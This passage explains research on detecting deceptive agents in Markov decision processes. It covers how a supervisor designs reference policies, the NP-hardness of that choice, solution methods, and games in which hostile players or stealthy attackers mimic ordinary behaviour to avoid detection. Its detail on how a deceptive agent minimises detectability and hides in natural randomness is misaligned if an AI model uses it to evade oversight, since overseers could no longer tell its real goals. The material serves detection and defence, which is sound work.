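In the four-state example, suppose the supervisor wants to reach s1 or s2 with probability at least 0.9, and the agent has to reach s3 with probability 0.1. The reference policy "always β" leads to s1 or s2 with probability exactly 0.9 and to s3 with probability 0.1, so the agent can achieve its task by obeying, and the minimum divergence is zero. The reference policy "always α" leads to s1 or s2 with certainty and never to s3, so any policy that achieves the agent's task has infinite divergence.

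Under the maximin criterion, all reference policies that rule out the agent's target are equally good, however long the supervisor may have to wait for proof of a deviation.

Even when the best value is finite, the supervisor may only be able to approach it, so a best reference policy may not exist. Karabag and colleagues prove that one exists if every action available in a state gives every possible next state a positive probability. The grids satisfy this condition because a robot can slip in any direction. The proof also assumes that the recurrent states are the same under all reference policies, as they are in the grids. Otherwise, the supervisor might have to solve a separate problem for each possible set of recurrent states, and the number of sets can double with each additional state.

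### Two local optima

The supervisor's problem is not convex. Karabag and colleagues show this with the small MDP that has two target states, q1 and q2, and a third final state, q3. The agent must reach q1 or q2 with certainty, so it always chooses γ, whatever the reference policy is. The supervisor has no task of its own in this example.

| Action | q1 | q2 | q3 | Divergence if the reference policy always chooses this action |
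|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| β | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.22 |
| γ | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

If the reference policy chooses α, β and γ with probabilities a, b and c, the divergence is

0.4 ln( 0.4 / (0.32a + 0.15b + 0.4c) ) + 0.6 ln( 0.6 / (0.08a + 0.15b + 0.6c) ).

This function is convex in a, b and c. Convexity helps an agent that minimises, but the supervisor maximises, and a convex function can have a separate peak at each corner of the permitted region. "Always α" and "always β" are both local optima, and an equal mixture of the two gives only 1.20. Among mixtures of α and β, the lowest point is at a ≈ 0.33, so a local search that starts below that value climbs to "always β" and stops at 1.22.

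The agent's problem also looked non-convex when written with action probabilities, but it became convex when written with occupation measures. No similar change of variables can make the supervisor's problem convex. That problem has local optima with different values, which a convex problem cannot have, and any continuous one-to-one change of variables that covers all stationary reference policies would preserve them.

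If the MDP involves only a single choice, the agent's minimum divergence is a convex function of the reference policy, so some best reference policy lies at a corner of the permitted region. Without tasks, the corners are the deterministic policies. Each task cuts off part of the region and can create new corners where the policy mixes several actions. With one or two tasks, the supervisor can compare all the corners, but their number can grow exponentially as tasks are added.

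### Why finding the best reference policy is NP-hard

If the targets are absorbing, the supervisor can find a reference policy that achieves all its tasks by solving a linear program, which takes time polynomial in the number of states, actions and tasks. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every MDP unless P = NP.

The proof by Karabag and colleagues starts from the set partition problem, which asks whether one can choose some of n given subsets of a collection so that every element belongs to exactly one chosen subset. This problem is NP-hard. In 1996, Matsui translated it into a linear multiplicative program, which minimises the product of two linear expressions under linear constraints. Matsui's constraints only require the variables to lie between 0 and 1, but the minimum is at or below a certain value exactly when the set partition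 problem has a solution.

Karabag, Ornik and Topcu then build an MDP whose best reference policy solves Matsui's program. The agent makes one choice, in s0, and every other state is absorbing. The action δ leads to state w1 or w2, each with probability one half. The agent must reach w1 with probability at least one half. Every other action leads to w1 with a lower probability, so the agent always chooses δ.

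The supervisor's tasks rule out δ for the reference policy and encode Matsui's constraints on the other actions. Let k1 and k2 be the probabilities that an obedient agent reaches w1 and w2. The path divergence is

½ ln( 1/(2 k1) ) + ½ ln( 1/(2 k2) ) = −½ ln(4 k1 k2).

To maximise it, the supervisor has to minimise the product of k1 and k2, which are both linear in the reference policy's action probabilities. This minimisation is Matsui's program, and its size is polynomial in n, so a fast method for finding the best reference policy would also solve the set partition problem fast.

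The difficulty in this construction comes from maximising the KL divergence under many overlapping tasks, not from anticipating the agent's response, since the agent's policy is fixed from the start. The construction also needs extremely precise transition probabilities, which involve powers of n^(n⁴), a number with 437 digits for n = 5. The proof therefore leaves open how hard it is to find a nearly optimal reference policy for an MDP with ordinary probabilities and a few tasks.

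### Dualization

The first of three practical methods replaces the agent's minimisation with a maximisation. The simplest case uses only the probability p with which an obedient agent reaches the target. For any number m ≥ 0, every deceptive policy that meets the task threshold satisfies

KL(A||S) ≥ mν − ln(1 − p + p exp(m)).

This follows from the same rearrangement that gave the best reweighting of paths. In the four-state example with the reference policy "always β" and ν = 0.2, m = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.037, and the best choice, m = 0.81, gives the exact minimum of 0.044.

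For a general MDP, the dual problem has one multiplier for the task and others for the remaining constraints. Strong duality holds for the agent's convex program, so the best multipliers again give the agent's exact minimum. The supervisor can then maximize the dual objective over the reference policy and the multipliers together.

The combined problem is still not convex because it contains products of multipliers and reference probabilities. A solver such as IPOPT, which Karabag and colleagues use for their non-convex problems, can guarantee at most a local optimum. But any permitted choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the agent's divergence, so even if the search stops early, the supervisor knows that the current reference policy guarantees at least that much divergence.

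### The alternating direction method of multipliers

The number of variables in the combined problem is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) splits the problem into smaller ones. It can do this because the divergence is a sum over states, and each term depends only on the occupation measures in one state. Only the flow and task conditions connect the states.

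The algorithm keeps two versions of each party's occupation measures, a working version and a copy, and repeats three steps:

1. In each state separately, solve a small maximin problem for the working versions, with a penalty for differing from the copies.
2. Add a running correction to each working version, and make the copy the closest set of occupation measures that satisfies the flow and task conditions.
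3. Add the remaining difference between the working version and the copy to the running correction.

When the two versions agree, the supervisor's version gives the reference policy. The number of variables in each small problem is proportional only to the number of actions in one state, but the problem is still not convex. Researchers have proved that ADMM converges for some non-convex problems, but Karabag and colleagues know of no result that covers theirs, so the method is not guaranteed to converge.

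### Minimising the obedient agent's chance of success

The third method ignores most of the path distribution. The coin-flip bound on the agent's divergence rises as p falls, so the supervisor can look for the reference policy with the lowest p that still achieves the supervisor's tasks. This is a linear program, and standard software finds its global optimum quickly. If p can be zero, the resulting reference policy is also optimal for the original problem, because the divergence is infinite. It is also optimal in the four-state example, because the agent can attain the coin-flip bound there whatever the reference policy.

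In general, the linear program can choose a poor reference policy. In the MDP with two local optima, an obedient agent reaches the target with probability 0.40 under "always α" and 0.30 under "always β". The linear program therefore selects "always β", which gives a divergence of 1.22, although "always α" gives 1.30. It does not account for the deceptive agent having to end in q2 in 60% of its runs, which is unusual under "always α".

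Whether this is a mistake depends on what the supervisor wants. The agent never ends in q3, so the supervisor can raise the alarm whenever none of n runs ends there. This test never misses the agent and has the lowest possible sum of the two error probabilities. Its false-alarm probability is 0.30ⁿ under "always β" and 0.40ⁿ under "always α", or 2.7% and 6.4% for three runs. By this standard, the linear program's choice, "always β", is better for every number of runs. "Always α" can give fewer false alarms only if the supervisor tolerates some missed detections. With a limit of 5% on missed detections, Strassen's formula implies that it does so only after roughly 200 runs, when both false-alarm probabilities are below 10⁻⁹⁰.

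The loss can be serious in other cases. If α led to q2 with probability 0.0001 instead of 0.08, the linear program would still select "always β", which gives a divergence of 1.22, although 5.3 would be attainable. "Always β" stops being even a local optimum once the probability of q2 under α falls below about 0.037. With that probability at 0.0001, a supervisor who used "always α" and raised the alarm if any of four runs ended in q2 would have a false-alarm rate of 0.04% and miss the agent in 2.6% of cases. Under "always β", the lowest false-alarm rate for the same rate of missed detections is 0.76%, about twenty times as high.

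### The 4-by-4 grid

Karabag and colleagues test ADMM on a 4-by-4 grid where moves go astray in the same way as in the larger grid. The robot starts in the top-left cell. The supervisor wants it to reach an absorbing green cell, which it eventually does under any policy. The agent wants to visit one of several red cells with probability at least 0.3.

The reference policy gradually moves away from the red cells, and after a few tens of iterations the divergence is close to its limit of 0.150. The linear program also produces a reference policy with a divergence of 0.150. This agreement is encouraging, but it does not prove that 0.150 is the global optimum, because neither method gives an upper bound on the divergence that another reference policy could achieve.

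The paper plots the divergence of the algorithm's current deceptive policy and that of the best response to the current reference policy over the iterations. When the divergence of the current deceptive policy rises suddenly, that of the best response falls. At these points, the algorithm is tailoring the reference policy to a poor deceptive policy, which makes the reference policy weaker against a good one. A supervisor should therefore judge a reference policy by the agent's best response, which the convex program computes exactly.

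The low value of 0.150 implies, by the coin-flip bound, that an obedient robot visits a red cell with probability at least 0.10 even under the linear program's reference policy, which makes such visits as rare as possible. Slips alone take the robot there that often, so the agent has some cover under any reference policy. By Pinsker's inequality, the supervisor's two error probabilities add up to at least one half for the first three runs.

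### How the supervisor's own tasks give the agent cover

In the 20-by-20 grid, the agent could deviate at a much lower divergence under the less restrictive reference policy. A supervisor who wants to expose deviation should therefore choose a reference policy with as little randomness as possible, though the supervisor's tasks may require some variety.

The four-state example shows the trade-off. Suppose that α leads to s1 and that the supervisor also needs to reach s2 in a certain share of runs. Only β leads to s2, and it also leads to s3 with probability 0.1. The best reference policy chooses β just often enough to reach s2 in the required share of runs, and α otherwise. The table gives the minimum divergence for an agent that must reach s3 with probability 0.2.

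| Required probability of s2 | Obedient agent's probability of s3 | Agent's minimum divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.88 |
| 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.044 |

The drop in divergence from infinity to 0.88 exaggerates the supervisor's loss. Over ten runs, a supervisor who raises an alarm at the first run that ends in s3 misses the deviating agent in 11% of cases in both rows, and the false-alarm rate rises only from zero to 1%. The supervisor loses more further down the table. When an obedient agent ends in s3 in one run out of ten on average, a single such run is hardly evidence of deviation.

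The supervisor in the 4-by-4 grid only cares whether the robot arrives, so the reference policy can make detours around the red cells without penalty. A supervisor who also cares about time could limit the expected number of steps. This limit is linear in the occupation measures, so the third method would still be a linear program, but the shorter routes might pass closer to the red cells.

### A supervisor who does not know the agent's target

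All three methods assume that the supervisor knows the agent's target, and the first two also need its task threshold. This is a strong assumption, because a supervisor who knows that the agent is trying to reach the red cell has already partly exposed it. A reference policy that avoids one cell must also send the robot somewhere else, and an agent whose real target lies on that route can reach it by following the policy.

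If the supervisor has a short list of suspected targets, it can adapt the linear program to minimise an obedient agent's highest probability of reaching any one of them. The program stays linear. If the task threshold is the same for every target, the coin-flip bound for the target an obedient agent is most likely to reach holds for all of them. Karabag and colleagues leave the case where the supervisor has to learn the agent's task to future work.

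### Opponents who act during the process

On the San Francisco street map, the reference policy describes how average drivers behave, so nobody chooses it. An opponent who can't choose the reference policy may still be able to influence events as they unfold. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) describes a game in which a hostile player tries to win while looking like an average player. The average player's policy serves as the reference policy S, and both sides know it. At every step, the player and the opponent choose actions simultaneously, and both actions affect the next state. Each sees the state and the other's past actions.

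The hostile player must win with certainty and wants to keep the divergence of its runs from an average player's runs as small as possible. The opponent wants the divergence to be large. The opponent's action probabilities and the transition probabilities are the same whoever is playing, so they cancel. What remains is the divergence between the two players' action probabilities, summed over the states that the game visits. Let v(s) be the value of the remaining game in state s. Then

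v(s) = min over A(·|s) of [ KL( A(·|s) || S(·|s) ) + max over the opponent's action probabilities of the expected v(next state) ].

This game is much easier to solve than the supervisor's design problem. The opponent can change only which states the game visits, and the expected value of the next state is linear in the opponent's action probabilities. The expression in brackets is convex in the player's own action probabilities, so the order of minimising and maximising does not matter. Karabag and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists if the hostile player can win with certainty at finite divergence. Value iteration finds this equilibrium by applying the equation repeatedly until v converges.

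### Telling attackers from ordinary clients

In one example, the hostile player is a client that tries to overload a server by making it process two requests at once. The server can reject a request, but must accept it if the client repeats it. Ordinary clients sometimes overload the server by accident. They make a new request with probability 0.1 just after the server has accepted one, and with probability 0.7 if the server is idle and has just rejected one.

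Solving the equation with the paper's probabilities gives an equilibrium in which the server rejects every request it is allowed to reject. An ordinary client then overloads the server in 14% of runs, compared with 57% if the server accepts every request, so an overload becomes much stronger evidence of an attack. The attacker's minimum divergence is 1.93 against this server and 0.96 against one that accepts or rejects requests by tossing a coin.

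Karabag and colleagues' simulations match this ranking. A likelihood-ratio test identifies attackers more accurately when the server uses its equilibrium policy than when it tosses a coin. The attacker is also harder to identify when it uses its own equilibrium policy than when it makes a request at every step. However, the divergence covers the whole run, including the overload, so a high value does not mean the server identifies the attacker in time to prevent the damage.

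The second example is a chase across a city grid. At each step, every intersection is blocked with probability 0.5. A pursuer has to wait at a blocked intersection, but an evader can cross illegally. At a clear intersection, an evader can also speed by moving two blocks at once. The table shows how often each of the two kinds of evader does something suspicious and how much divergence the hostile one adds in that step, calculated from the published action probabilities.

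| Situation | Suspicious action | Average evader | Hostile evader | Added divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks apart, both intersections clear | Speeding | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| One block apart, both clear | Speeding | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| One block apart, both blocked | Illegal crossing | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| One block apart, only the evader's blocked | Illegal crossing | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.64 |

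The hostile evader behaves almost normally while the pursuer cannot move, and reveals its hostility only when waiting could get it captured. An opponent can use this by steering the game towards situations where the hostile player can win only by acting unusually.

If the opponent does not play its equilibrium policy, the hostile player can achieve a lower divergence. It first has to learn how the opponent behaves, though, and experimenting would reveal that it is hostile. Karabag and colleagues give an algorithm that learns only from runs in which the hostile player behaves like an average player. In the chase, the evader uses it to exploit a pursuer that moves at random. The number of runs needed for the theoretical guarantee grows exponentially with the divergence divided by the permitted probability of losing. For an equilibrium divergence of 1.93 and a 5% probability of losing, it exceeds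 10⁴⁵, far more than any player could collect.

### Reducing the damage from a stealthy attack

A controller may care less about catching an attacker than about limiting the harm. Patil and colleagues study this problem for continuous systems in which natural noise disturbs a vehicle and an attacker can add a push disguised as noise. The controller chooses its input u to minimise, and the attacker chooses the push to maximise,

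E_A[C] − λ KL(A||S),

where C is the controller's cost and S describes the natural noise. Both sides know λ, the attacker's exchange rate between damage and detectability.

For any fixed control policy, the best attack brings this quantity to

λ ln E_S[ exp(C/λ) ],

an average over runs without an attack. The controller can therefore prepare for the attacker by minimising this average, a known problem called risk-sensitive control. If the cost is normally distributed with mean μ and variance v, the formula gives μ + v/(2λ). With λ = 1, a plan with a certain cost of 1 is then better than one with a mean cost of 0.8 and a variance of 1, which counts as 1.3. An attacker can hide only in outcomes that also occur naturally, so a plan whose cost hardly varies leaves it little to exploit.

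Patil and colleagues show that when the controller's cost is quadratic in its input, the problem is also equivalent to a form of H-infinity control, in which an engineer designs for the worst disturbance, with a penalty on the disturbance's energy. The solution also protects against attackers who trade off damage against divergence at other rates. If V is the value of the game, the controller's expected cost under any attack with divergence D is at most V + λD.

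Both sides can compute their policies by path-integral sampling if the noise enters through the same inputs as the control and control actions are penalized less where the noise is strong. In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle has to reach a destination without entering an unsafe region. With the paper's settings and λ = 0.1, the attacker's best push always opposes the controller's correction and cancels a tenth of it. At λ = 0.01 it would cancel the whole correction, but the sampling method requires λ to be greater than 0.01.

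Without an attack, none of 100 simulated paths enters the unsafe region. Under an attack that the controller does not expect, some paths enter it, and more do when λ is lower. A controller that plans for the attack with λ = 0.1 avoids the region. A second experiment, with a car that must stay on a road, has the same outcome at λ = 1.5. With 100 paths, a crash rate of up to about 3% could easily go unnoticed. Patil and colleagues report only crashes, so the experiments do not show whether the new control policy makes the attacker easier to detect.
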